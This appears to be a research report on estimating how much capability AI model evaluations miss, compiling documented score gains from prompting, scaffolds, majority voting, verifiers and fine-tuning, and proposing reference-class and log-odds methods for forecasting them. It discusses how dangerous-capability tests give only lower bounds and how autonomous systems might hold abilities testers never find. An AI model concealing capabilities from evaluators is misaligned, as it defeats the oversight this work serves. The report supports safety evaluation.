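# Estimating Hidden AI Capability from Past Gains Made After Release

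## What is hidden headroom, and why look to past gains to estimate it?

AI companies and government institutes test new AI models to learn what the models can do, and in particular whether they could help someone cause serious harm. A test score depends on both the model and how well the testers use it. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, often do better when someone writes clearer instructions, connects them to software tools, lets them try several times or gives them a little extra training. People keep finding such improvements long after a model's release, so its score on the same test can rise by a wide margin without the expense of training a new model. Hidden headroom is the capability that a test misses for this reason. One way to estimate it for a new model is to collect the gains that older models made after their first tests and use them as a guide.

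OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of one kind of task in CyberSecEval 2, a set of software security tests. Project Naptime later ran the same model inside a new scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The model then succeeded on 71% of those tasks with a single attempt and on 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite this case to show how much testers can miss, and they report similarly large gains from other techniques applied after training. They add that a single underlying model often improves steadily and significantly even on tests where there has been no sudden jump.

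### Elicitation, demonstrated capability and headroom

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolds, sampling (drawing several answers and keeping the best) or fine-tuning (a short round of further training on chosen examples). In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute also includes having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Its staff describe elicitation as part science and part craft, and they find that methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. They also cite estimates from research that the gains equal those from five to twenty times more training compute, a measure called compute-equivalent gain.

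Demonstrated capability is the score a model has reached with the elicitation methods people have tried. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% to 100% because people worked with the same model in different ways.

Headroom is the further score that the same model could reach beyond its demonstrated capability. In symbols:

H(b, t) = S(b, t) − S₀

Here S₀ is the demonstrated capability, b is a budget of money, staff time and computing, t is a date, and S(b, t) is the best score a particular actor could get from the model by date t within budget b.

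H has no value until someone fills in the letters in brackets. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, first scored 5%. If the budget allows one attempt at each task, the later results imply headroom of at least 66 points. If it allows several attempts, the headroom is 95 points. If it covers only a repeat of the original test, the headroom is about zero, apart from chance variation. If t falls before anyone had thought of the new scaffold, that scaffold does not count, and nobody knows what the best available alternative would have scored.

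Headroom depends as much on who is using the model as on their budget. The AI Security Institute points out that people who might misuse a model differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Professional testers can also have advantages that ordinary users lack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) mentions fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training, whereas the public may have only monitored access through the company's servers. Headroom can therefore be negative for an amateur, who will never get as much out of the model as the testers did. It may be large for a well-funded state, and the testers' advantage mostly disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

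Headroom is harder to estimate when the worry is that an AI system might do harm on its own initiative, because the system may use abilities that no human tester found. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would then have to come close to the model's true limit, and they see no way at present to justify a claim to have done so. An estimate of headroom for human misuse can at least start from a realistic budget and a date, but neither has an obvious value for an autonomous system.

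### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not manage to bring it out, and the result looks the same in both cases. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. A better scaffold, more fine-tuning or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success. A model may also learn a missing skill from material in its context while it works, so weak results on parts of a task do not rule out success on the whole.

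Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this argument into mathematical form. They place danger on a single scale and write yₜ for the model's true level. Testers report ŷ, the highest level that any of their tests detects. A test aimed above the true level always fails, so ŷ can fall short of yₜ but never exceed it. How far it falls short depends on r(u), the sensitivity of the tests at each level u of the scale. The probability that the report comes out no higher than some level y is

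F(y) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y up to yₜ.

Suppose the sensitivity is the same everywhere, at 0.5 per unit of the scale, and a model's true level lies two units above a threshold that testers care about. The chance that they miss the crossing is exp(−1), or about 37%. Doubling the sensitivity cuts it to exp(−2), about 14%. Where the sensitivity is zero the tests are blind, and their silence carries no information at all. (The numbers are only for illustration. Bova and colleagues themselves expect that quantifying F accurately will usually be hard.)

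The model gives the probability of each test result for a given true level. Someone deciding whether to stop testing has the reverse problem, because they know the result but not the true level. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would call for stricter safeguards and a new AI model has scored 40. The decision depends on the probability that H(b, t) is at least 20 points for the relevant actors and period. The score of 40 does not supply that probability, and the lower-bound argument shows only that it is above zero. If that were enough to forbid stopping, no round of testing could ever end. Developers have dealt with this difficulty by leaving a safety buffer, a gap between the measured level that triggers safeguards and the level thought dangerous, but choosing the size of the gap involves a judgment about how large H is.

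Barnett and Thiergart would object that repeated failures alone, however carefully counted, are not strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. They are right, which is why evidence from other models is useful. That evidence cannot turn the lower bound on a model's capability into an upper bound, but it can help estimate how likely the model is to have capabilities above the lower bound, provided that future elicitation techniques have effects similar in size to past ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this may not hold, because better elicitation methods could produce sudden jumps.

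### Priors, quantiles and predictions

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of a quantity. Here, a prior is the probability distribution over a model's headroom that someone holds before testing the model further. They then revise it using new test results.

A distribution is easiest to read by its quantiles. The 80% quantile is the value that the outcome has an 80% chance of not exceeding. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* gives the example of an imaginary building scheme whose expected expenses add up to £280,000. Once the planners allow for what might go wrong, the 50% quantile of the cost is £312,000, the 80% quantile is £348,000, and the chance of staying within £280,000 is only 12%. The average, £320,000, is above the 50% quantile because costs can overshoot by much more than they can undershoot. Headroom probably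 has the same lopsided shape, with many modest gains and a few large ones like GPT-4 Turbo's.

Past gains are used to estimate the predictive distribution, which is the distribution of the next model's gain. It has to include two kinds of uncertainty. First, past models gained different amounts, so the next gain would be uncertain even if we knew exactly how gains are distributed. Second, we have to estimate that distribution from a limited number of cases, and an average or quantile calculated from eight cases could have been quite different with another eight. A forecast that leaves out the second uncertainty is too narrow, and the error is worse when there are fewer cases.

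### The outside view

The idea of forecasting one case from a record of others owes much to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) separates evidence about a particular case, such as a new novel's plot and author, from evidence about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely heavily on the first kind and neglect the second, even when the first is weak. One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of late projects. Kahneman and Tversky trace it to an "internal approach", in which planners think through the parts of the task. For example, a building will open on time if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial.

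Testers are in a similar position when they ask what else they might have tried. If they think of ten more techniques and give each an independent 10% chance of raising the score a lot, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. This doesn't include techniques that nobody has thought of.

As a remedy, Kahneman and Tversky propose an "external approach", which later writers call the outside view. The forecaster asks how long similar projects usually take instead of trying to imagine how the plan could fail. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage budget overrun than by cost. Similarly, two models of very different ability may be comparable in how much they gained after their first test. They caution that a record of similar cases is a kind of data, which becomes a prior only when someone adopts it as their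 state of belief before looking further at the case.

### Reference-class forecasting and the cost of railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for the Department for Transport. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) sets out three steps. Planners first choose a reference class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. They then establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, normally from at least ten projects. Finally, they judge where the new project falls in that distribution.

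For the second step, Flyvbjerg had 252 projects in Europe and North America: 172 roads, 46 railways and 34 bridges or tunnels. He calculated the percentage by which each project's final cost had exceeded the estimate at the time of approval. Half of the roads had overrun by no more than about 15%, and 80% by no more than 32%. Planners add these percentages, called "uplifts", to their own estimates. If they expect a motorway to cost £100 million and their client accepts an even chance of overspending, the budget becomes £115 million. If the client wants the risk of overspending down to 20%, it becomes £132 million. For a railway with the same initial estimate, the two budgets would be £140 million and £157 million.

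Which figure to use depends on who bears the loss. Flyvbjerg reserves the 50% uplift for those who can tolerate a high risk of overspending, or who fund many projects and can cover overruns on some with savings on others. For a single project with no further funds, he recommends the 80% or 90% level. Missing a dangerous capability is like the single project, because overestimating one model's capability does not make up for underestimating another's.

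The uplifts have changed as more projects have been added to the data. In the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), the railway class has 355 projects, up from 46. Its 80% quantile rose only from 57% to 60%, but its median fell from 40% to 19%. For roads, the median stayed the same and the 80% quantile rose from 32% to 47%, which would add £15 million to the safer budget for the motorway. Estimates from small classes are even less reliable. Six British bridges and tunnels had a median overrun of 51%, against 20% for all 117 in the international data, though a statistical test could not establish a real difference. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the 2020 update for the department, considers any class with fewer than 20 projects too small for proper forecasting. The 2004 threshold was ten.

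Some evidence suggests that the method works. The 2020 review lists studies in which reference-class forecasts were more accurate than conventional estimates, including one of 420 building projects in Turkey. The consultancy also supplies the database behind the uplifts, so it is not a disinterested judge, and it adds that the method does better only when the class is large and the past projects resemble the new one. Resemblance is hard to judge because a case can belong to several classes. A novel belongs with others by its author, others on its topic and hardcover novels in general, and each class may give a different forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

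The third step leaves room for the old bias to return, as Flyvbjerg admits, because every team is inclined to believe its own project safer than most. Kahneman and Tversky offer a rule that limits the damage. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the publisher's hunches correlate with actual sales at 0.6. The forecast should keep only 0.6 of the distance between hunch and average:

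4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

Testers who believe they elicited a model unusually well could lower their headroom estimate by the same rule, but only as far as such beliefs have predicted smaller gains later.

### Where the analogy with AI testing weakens

In AI testing, the first test score corresponds to the approved budget, the later gain to the overrun, and the allowance for headroom to the uplift. Planners and testers also share a motive for optimism, since both usually work for or alongside people who want the project to go ahead.

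The first weakness is that a model has no equivalent of a final cost. The Department for Transport calculates an overrun as actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus one, using the actual cost at completion. A model never reaches completion in this sense, because someone may beat its best score next year with a technique that nobody has invented yet. When GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 71%, the gain showed that its headroom had been at least 66 points. Only the 100% result is final, because a score cannot go higher, and even that doesn't show how much further the model could have gone on harder tasks.

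Past gains are what statisticians call censored observations, because a model may go on improving after its gains are measured. The standard example is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know only that those patients survived for at least a certain number of months, and averaging the survival times as if they had died on the last day would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Treating past gains as final is instead falsely reassuring, because it sets the quantiles of headroom too low. The error is largest for recent models and for models that few people kept trying to improve.

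## Which gains after release are documented, and how large were they?

Two scores for "the same model" can differ for reasons unrelated to elicitation. The company may have replaced the model and kept the name, or the later test may contain different questions. It's also possible that nobody recorded the date of the first test. Anyone adding up past gains therefore needs a rule for what counts as a gain.

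A usable case meets three conditions. First, the model is the same before and after, or the later version is the earlier one fine-tuned with no more than 10% of its original training compute. Second, both scores come from the same tasks. Third, both scores are dated, because headroom is defined only over a stated period.

The 10% limit comes from *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a working paper that Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote for the risk assessments of the organisation SaferAI. They use "post-training enhancement" for any technique that raises a model's performance without training a new one. They cap the one-time cost at 10% of the training cost and the running cost at 100 times that of the plain model, and they call both numbers very arbitrary. The cap on one-time cost is still useful, because a model that has had a great deal of further training is hard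 to tell from a new one. The cap on running cost is harder to defend here, because someone who needs a single dangerous answer may be willing to pay 200 times the usual price. It makes more sense to record the cost of each case than to exclude the expensive ones.

The main difficulty is dating the gains. Most researchers who study elicitation run one model in two ways within a few weeks and publish both scores. The gap between the scores measures how much the weaker method misses. It also measures a gain after release if the weaker method was standard when the model came out and the stronger one was developed later. If the researchers chose a weak method only as a baseline, the gap is a poor estimate of how much a competent tester would have missed.

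### Worked examples and written-out reasoning

Few-shot prompting is the oldest technique in the record. The user puts a few solved questions before the one to be answered, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. Lifland and colleagues date the technique to May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, so a tester could have used it on GPT-3 from the start.

Adding solved examples to a prompt helps little when a problem takes several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The model solved 3.3% of the problems with no examples and 8.1% with eight.

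*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed the examples in the prompt to show the working as well as the answer. One question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only an answer, the model replied 27. After an example that included the working, it calculated that 3 apples were left, then added 6 and got the correct answer, 9.

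When Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight examples of this kind, its score on MultiArith rose from 8.1% to 44.3%. The model and the problems were the same, but the method was 20 months newer. Kojima's team ran all of these tests in April and May 2022, so the 8.1% is a reconstruction of what a tester using 2020 methods would have found, not a score from 2020.

Wei and colleagues' best-known results are on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when its prompt contained plain examples and 56.9% when the examples included worked solutions. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3, went from 15.6% to 46.9%. These figures compare two ways of prompting each model side by side. PaLM and the technique both came out in 2022, so there was little time in which testers could have overlooked this ability.

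To test why written-out reasoning helps, Wei's team tried three substitutes for it on LaMDA, another Google model. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K with plain examples and 14.3% with examples that included reasoning. It scored 5.4% when the examples contained only the equation, 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the reasoning to give the model the same extra computation, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. The gain appeared only when the model wrote its steps in ordinary language before answering. A test that allows only an immediate answer therefore doesn't measure what the model can do only in steps.

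Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were not needed. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and asked for the final answer in a second call. This raised text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. That 61-point gain is relative to asking the bare question, but people already knew in 2022 that they should add examples. With eight plain examples the model scored 33.8%, so the improvement over established practice was about 45 points.

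The same sentence raised the original GPT-3's score from 3.3% to 19.0%, and anyone could have typed it in 2020. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell proposed a similar sentence in 2021, about splitting the problem into steps, but did not measure its effect. Kojima's team tested Reynolds and McDonell's sentence, and text-davinci-002 scored 72.2% with it. Part of the lag in a case like this is the time before somebody tests an idea already in circulation.

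Half a year later, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reported a longer version of the sentence, found by a program that searches automatically for better prompts. It raised the score on MultiArith from 78.7% to 82.0% and on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%. Kojima's team had already got 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K from text-davinci-002 that spring, using eight worked examples. So although both dates are known and the tasks are the same, the longer sentence only made the easier method slightly better and did not increase the model's demonstrated capability.

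### What a low first score can leave out

Some low scores come from how testers ask for an answer and read it. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 without examples on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge. The model scored 12.7% with one wording of the request for the final answer and 54.3% with another. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the lower score probably reflects answers that the scoring program could not read. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score by 42 points to 54.8% with the first wording and lowered it by 2 points to 52.3% with the second.

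Small changes to the prompt also affect accuracy. Kojima's team tried fifteen other sentences in place of "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith, including some that had nothing to do with arithmetic. Shortening it to "Let's think" lowered accuracy by 21 points. When told not to think and just to feel, the model scored 18.8%, about the same as with no instruction.

Results also depend on who writes the prompt. Wei and colleagues asked several members of their team to write reasoning examples independently. On a task that requires tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. In an early trial, two team members failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a five-item list, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often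 work in small teams against a deadline, so they may have recorded failures on tasks where another person's prompt would have succeeded.

### Several answers, a judge and a calculator

A model usually generates answers with some randomness, so its answer to the same question can vary. Majority voting, which its inventors called self-consistency, means asking the model the same question many times and submitting the most common answer. It helps because correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while wrong ones tend to lead to different answers. With 40 answers per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.9% to 74.4%, according to results that Kojima and colleagues collected from other teams. Testing with one answer per question would therefore have understated the score by 17.5 points.

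Another method trains a second model, called a verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The verifier rates a hundred candidate solutions and submits the one it rates highest. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on maths problems solved 33% of GSM8K on its own and 55% with a verifier. Kojima's team also reproduced these figures. Lifland and colleagues estimate that setting up the verifier takes about 0.05% of GPT-3's training compute and that running the method takes 200 times the normal compute. The method exceeds their limit on running compute, so they would not count it as a post-training enhancement. It would qualify under a rule that limits only training compute, and the extra running compute hardly matters when someone needs a single valuable answer.

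Tools can do the steps that a model does badly. Wei and colleagues used a short program to do the arithmetic in a model's reasoning. This added 2.7 points on GSM8K for text-davinci-002 and 1.7 for PaLM. LaMDA, which was weaker at arithmetic, gained 11.4 points on MAWPS, another set of word problems, while PaLM lost 1.3 points on a third set. The calculator helped most where the model set up the problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

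These gains build on one another. PaLM's rise from 17.9% to 74.4% on GSM8K came from prompting the model to write out its reasoning, and then from taking a majority vote over several sampled answers. Counting the two steps as separate cases overstates the number of documented cases, and leaving one out understates PaLM's total gain.

### GPT-4 on medical exams

The clearest published gain over time is GPT-4's on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Shortly after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Microsoft researchers tested it with five fixed examples in the prompt and got 81.4%. They kept the prompting simple on purpose, to show the model's baseline performance. In November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included several of the same researchers,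 reported 90.2% with a combination of techniques called Medprompt.

Medprompt has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for thousands of practice questions and discards those it got wrong. For each exam question, a search picks the five most similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answers five times, and the most common answer is used. The answer options are in a different order each time because models can favour an option for its position on the list. Nori's team attributed 3.4 points to the written-out reasoning and 2.2 each to the examples and the shuffled voting, but warned that these shares depend on the order in which they added the parts.

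Going from five examples and five answers to twenty examples and eleven answers more than doubled the number of calls to the model but added only another 0.4 points. At least within this method, the gains from extra computation soon became small.

To check whether they had tuned the prompt too closely to the test questions, the Medprompt team set aside a fifth of them and did not look at those until the end. Averaged over nine medical tests, Medprompt scored 91.3% on the unseen questions and 90.6% on the ones the team had worked with, so there is no sign of such tuning. The team could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training, which would inflate both scores and might make the difference between them too large or too small.

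GPT-4's gains on the nine tests ranged from 1.4 to 12.1 points, with a median of 6.8. The smallest was on Professional Medicine, where its score rose from 93.8% to 95.2%, and the largest was on College Medicine, where it rose from 76.9% to 89.0%. All nine gains come from one model, one method and one pair of dates.

The two MedQA scores may also come from different models. A table in the follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), lists the Medprompt scores under GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version that the paper dates to November 2023. The table gives the 81.4% the same label, which cannot be right, since a note under the table traces that score to the original GPT-4 release. If Medprompt did run on the newer model, some of the 8.8-point gain on MedQA came from the model rather than the prompting. The same paper has a cleaner comparison on the Japanese medical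 licensing exam of February 2024, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% with five examples and 92.7% with Medprompt. That gain of 5.4 points is about 15 of the exam's 275 questions.

### Scaffolds for software and security work

Unlike answering an exam question, repairing a program takes many steps. A scaffold runs each command the model proposes and gives it the output, until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

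Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple scaffold to test models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that people have checked. It gave the model two ways to run commands and a tool for editing files, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (short pieces of text). With this scaffold, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. On the public leaderboard, the best scaffold known to use the same model had reached 62.2%.

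The 29-point gap between 33% and 62.2% is often mistaken for a gain after release. The 62.2% score came first, in 2024. Pimpale's team later built the simple scaffold that scored 33%, to compare 17 models uniformly. It left out techniques that other people already used, such as picking the best of several attempts or using separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

Some of these additions are tailored to the test. Every task in SWE-bench Verified contains a bug to isolate and a fix to test, and a scaffold written with that knowledge does part of the model's planning. That help disappears on unfamiliar work, so the 62.2% may overstate what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done elsewhere. But someone trying to misuse a model could prepare in the same way for one particular goal, and in that case the higher score is the relevant one.

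Pimpale's team also fitted trends to scores with little elicitation and to the best public scores. For January 2026, the trends gave 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a test based on cybersecurity work. The team thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because far fewer people had tried to improve scores there. A small gap can mean that the model cannot do much better or that nobody has worked on the test, and the scores alone do not show which.

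For security work, the largest rise is still GPT-4 Turbo's on CyberSecEval 2, after Project Naptime changed the scaffold. It meets the condition about dates only loosely. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 and Barnett and Thiergart described the rise in 2024, so it took at most 13 months. The increase from 71% to 100% came from extra attempts alone, so a tester who allowed one attempt per task would have missed it even with the better scaffold.

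### Fine-tuning

Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which raises the question of when it stops being the same model. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on examples of people following instructions and on a second model's predictions of which answers people would prefer. Lifland and colleagues estimate that this further training used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training, far below the 10% limit.

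Kojima and colleagues tested GPT-3 and a fine-tuned InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, on MultiArith with the same prompts. With "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 scored 19.0% and text-davinci-001 scored 47.8%. With eight worked examples, GPT-3 scored 44.3% and text-davinci-001 scored 36.8%. The gain from fine-tuning is about 29 points with the first prompt, but 3.5 points when each model's best score across all prompts is compared, because worked examples had already brought out most of what fine-tuning made easier to reach.

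The successor, text-davinci-002, is harder to classify. It scored 93.0% with eight worked examples. If it is GPT-3 with light further training, the rise from 8.1% is 85 points, more than GPT-4 Turbo gained on CyberSecEval 2 with a single attempt. If OpenAI did more than that, it is a different model and the rise doesn't count. Kojima's team understood the two InstructGPT models to differ in their fine-tuning data, but listed the lack of public information about that training as a limitation. Outsiders often cannot check the 10% rule for a company's own models.

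### Where elicitation gained little

Written-out reasoning did not improve scores on every test. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, text-davinci-002 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% when Wei and colleagues added reasoning to the examples, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, fell by 4.4 points. PaLM gained 1.8 points. On one-step arithmetic, text-davinci-002 scored 90.9% without the technique and about 2 points lower with it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and increasing the model's size does little to improve results without the technique.

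The gain from written-out reasoning depended on the size of the model. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 4.9% to 4.1% for the smallest PaLM (8 billion parameters), rose from 9.6% to 29.9% for the middle one (62 billion), and rose by 39 points for the largest. Testers who had tried the method only on small models would have concluded that it didn't help.

Techniques can also stop working on newer models. OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to write out reasoning before it answers. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples in the prompt. Nori and colleagues ran it three times with each of several prompts and found that adding five examples lowered the score significantly, while a prompt tailored to the task helped slightly. Voting over several answers was the only part of Medprompt that still gave a consistent gain on every test.

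An estimate of headroom should count a loss as zero, because a tester who finds that a new prompt lowers the score goes back to the old one, so the best score so far doesn't change. The record should still include zeros, because leaving them out would make the typical gain look larger than it is.

### The cases together

The table below lists fourteen cases. In the first six, the two scores come from different dates, and the other eight compare two set-ups side by side. Where researchers published several baselines, the "before" figure is the one closest to good practice at the time.

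| Model | Test | Before → after (%) | Gain (points) | Lag | Technique | Added cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | MultiArith | 8.1 → 44.3 | 36.2 | 20 months | Worked examples with reasoning | No training; about 10× per answer | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 78.7 → 82.0 | 3.3 (0 against its best earlier score) | 6 months | Automatic prompt search | One search | *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* |
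| GPT-4 (version uncertain) | MedQA | 81.4 → 90.2 | 8.8 | 8 months | Medprompt | 5 calls per question | Nori and colleagues, 2023 |
| GPT-4 (version uncertain) | College Medicine | 76.9 → 89.0 | 12.1 | 8 months | Medprompt | 5 calls per question | Nori and colleagues, 2023 |
| GPT-4 (version uncertain) | Professional Medicine | 93.8 → 95.2 | 1.4 | 8 months | Medprompt | 5 calls per question | Nori and colleagues, 2023 |
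| GPT-4 Turbo | CyberSecEval 2, one kind of task | 5 → 71 | 66 (95 with several attempts) | At most 13 months | Scaffold | More calls per task | Barnett and Thiergart |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 33.8 → 78.7 | 44.9 | Side by side | "Let's think step by step" | 2 calls per question | Kojima and colleagues |
| PaLM | GSM8K | 17.9 → 56.9 | 39.0 | Side by side | Worked examples with reasoning | About 10× per answer | Wei and colleagues |
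| PaLM | GSM8K | 56.9 → 74.4 | 17.5 | Side by side | Majority vote | 40 answers per question | Kojima and colleagues |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on maths | GSM8K | 33 → 55 | 22 | Side by side | Verifier | 0.05% of training; 200× per answer | Kojima and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | MultiArith | 44.3 → 47.8 | 3.5 | Side by side | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | About 0.3% of training | Kojima and colleagues |
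| text-davinci-002 | CommonsenseQA | 79.5 → 73.5 | −6.0 | Side by side | Worked examples with reasoning | About 10× per answer | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Japanese medical exam | 87.3 → 92.7 | 5.4 | Side by side | Medprompt | Several calls per question | Nori and colleagues, 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33 → 62.2 | 29 | Side by side | Scaffold | More tools and computing per task | Pimpale and colleagues |

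Among the six dated cases, the median gain is about 10 points if the automatic prompt search counts as zero, but this figure depends heavily on how the Medprompt results are counted. Three of the six cases are GPT-4 with Medprompt, and two of those, College Medicine and Professional Medicine, were included because they had the largest and smallest of the nine gains. If MedQA stands for all three, the remaining four gains are 0, 8.8, 36.2 and 66 points, and the median is 22.5. The side-by-side comparisons have a similar median of about 20 points, but that agreement partly reflects baselines, such as Pimpale's simple scaffold, that were not meant as best efforts.

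The gains range from 0 to 66 percentage points, or up to 95 with repeated attempts, and much of this variation is related to the starting score. The two largest gains over time were by GPT-3, which started at 8.1% on MultiArith, and GPT-4 Turbo, which started at 5% on CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 started at 93.8% on Professional Medicine, so it could not have gained more than 6.2 points. A low starting score does not make a large gain likely, though. LaMDA started at 6.5% on GSM8K and reached only 14.3% with the technique that tripled PaLM's score.

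The age of the models also limits this evidence. The newest model in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and six of the fourteen cases involve GPT-3 or one of its InstructGPT relatives. Companies now train models to do much of what raised those older models' scores, such as writing out the steps, so a tester in 2026 would get these gains without trying. In 2024, o1-preview already had less to gain from examples.

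The lags run from 6 to 20 months, but they depend more on when people published than on how fast models improve. GPT-3 could have produced its reasoning in 2020 if someone had asked for it. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose more in at most 13 months than GPT-3's did in 20. Each dated case also has only a starting score and one later score, because none of these teams retested the same model every few months with the best methods then available. These cases therefore support a rough guess at how much a model might gain within a year or two, but hardly any guess at how much of that gain would come in the first three months.

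## In what unit can gains on different tests be compared?

A forecast of a new model's headroom has to draw on gains that older models made on school arithmetic, medical exams and security tasks. A percentage point, the obvious unit for pooling these gains, means different things at different places on the scale. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the number of tasks a model completes. A rise from 85% to 95% adds only about 12% to that number, and its main effect is to cut failures by two thirds.

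The scale also stops at 100%, which capped GPT-4's possible gain on Professional Medicine at 6.2 points. A forecaster who treats such a gain as small will expect too little improvement from a model that starts at 10%.

### Log-odds

One repair is to replace each score with its log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

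L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 5% has −2.94 and a score of 95% has +2.94. The gain is the log-odds after the improvement minus the log-odds before it. A rise from 45% to 55% is a gain of 0.40. The rises from 5% to 15% and from 85% to 95% are gains of 1.21 each, because both multiply the odds by about 3.4. A ten-point rise near either end of the scale is therefore about three times as large a gain as a ten-point rise in the middle.

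The table converts some of the documented gains.

| Model and test | Before → after (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 | 5 → 71 | 66 | 3.84 |
| GPT-3, MultiArith | 8.1 → 44.3 | 36.2 | 2.20 |
| PaLM, GSM8K (written-out reasoning) | 17.9 → 56.9 | 39.0 | 1.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33 → 62.2 | 29 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, College Medicine | 76.9 → 89.0 | 12.1 | 0.89 |
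| PaLM, GSM8K (majority vote) | 56.9 → 74.4 | 17.5 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, MedQA | 81.4 → 90.2 | 8.8 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, Professional Medicine | 93.8 → 95.2 | 1.4 | 0.27 |

The largest gain is 47 times the smallest in points but only 14 times in log-odds. The unit also changes how some cases rank. Majority voting gave PaLM more points than Medprompt gave GPT-4 on College Medicine, but a smaller gain in log-odds.

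Log-odds work poorly at the ends of the scale. GPT-4 Turbo's 100% with several attempts has no log-odds, because the failure rate is zero. Statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but a perfect score then has log-odds of 3.7 on a 20-task test and 6.0 on a 200-task test, so the result depends on the length of the test. It is safer to record the gain as "more than 3.84", the amount GPT-4 Turbo had already gained at 71%. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at the bottom, since random guessing scores about 25% when there are four options.

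A more serious problem is that tests differ in how much their tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better model may go from failing nearly all to passing nearly all, and its log-odds will jump. If the tasks range from trivial to almost impossible, the same improvement will barely change the score. Comparing gains across tests therefore requires an outside measure of how much the model improved.

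### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training compute as that outside measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and models trained with more of it do better on most tests. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. They define it in four steps:

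1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement. The training should be "compute-optimal", so that no smaller amount of compute could have produced the same score.
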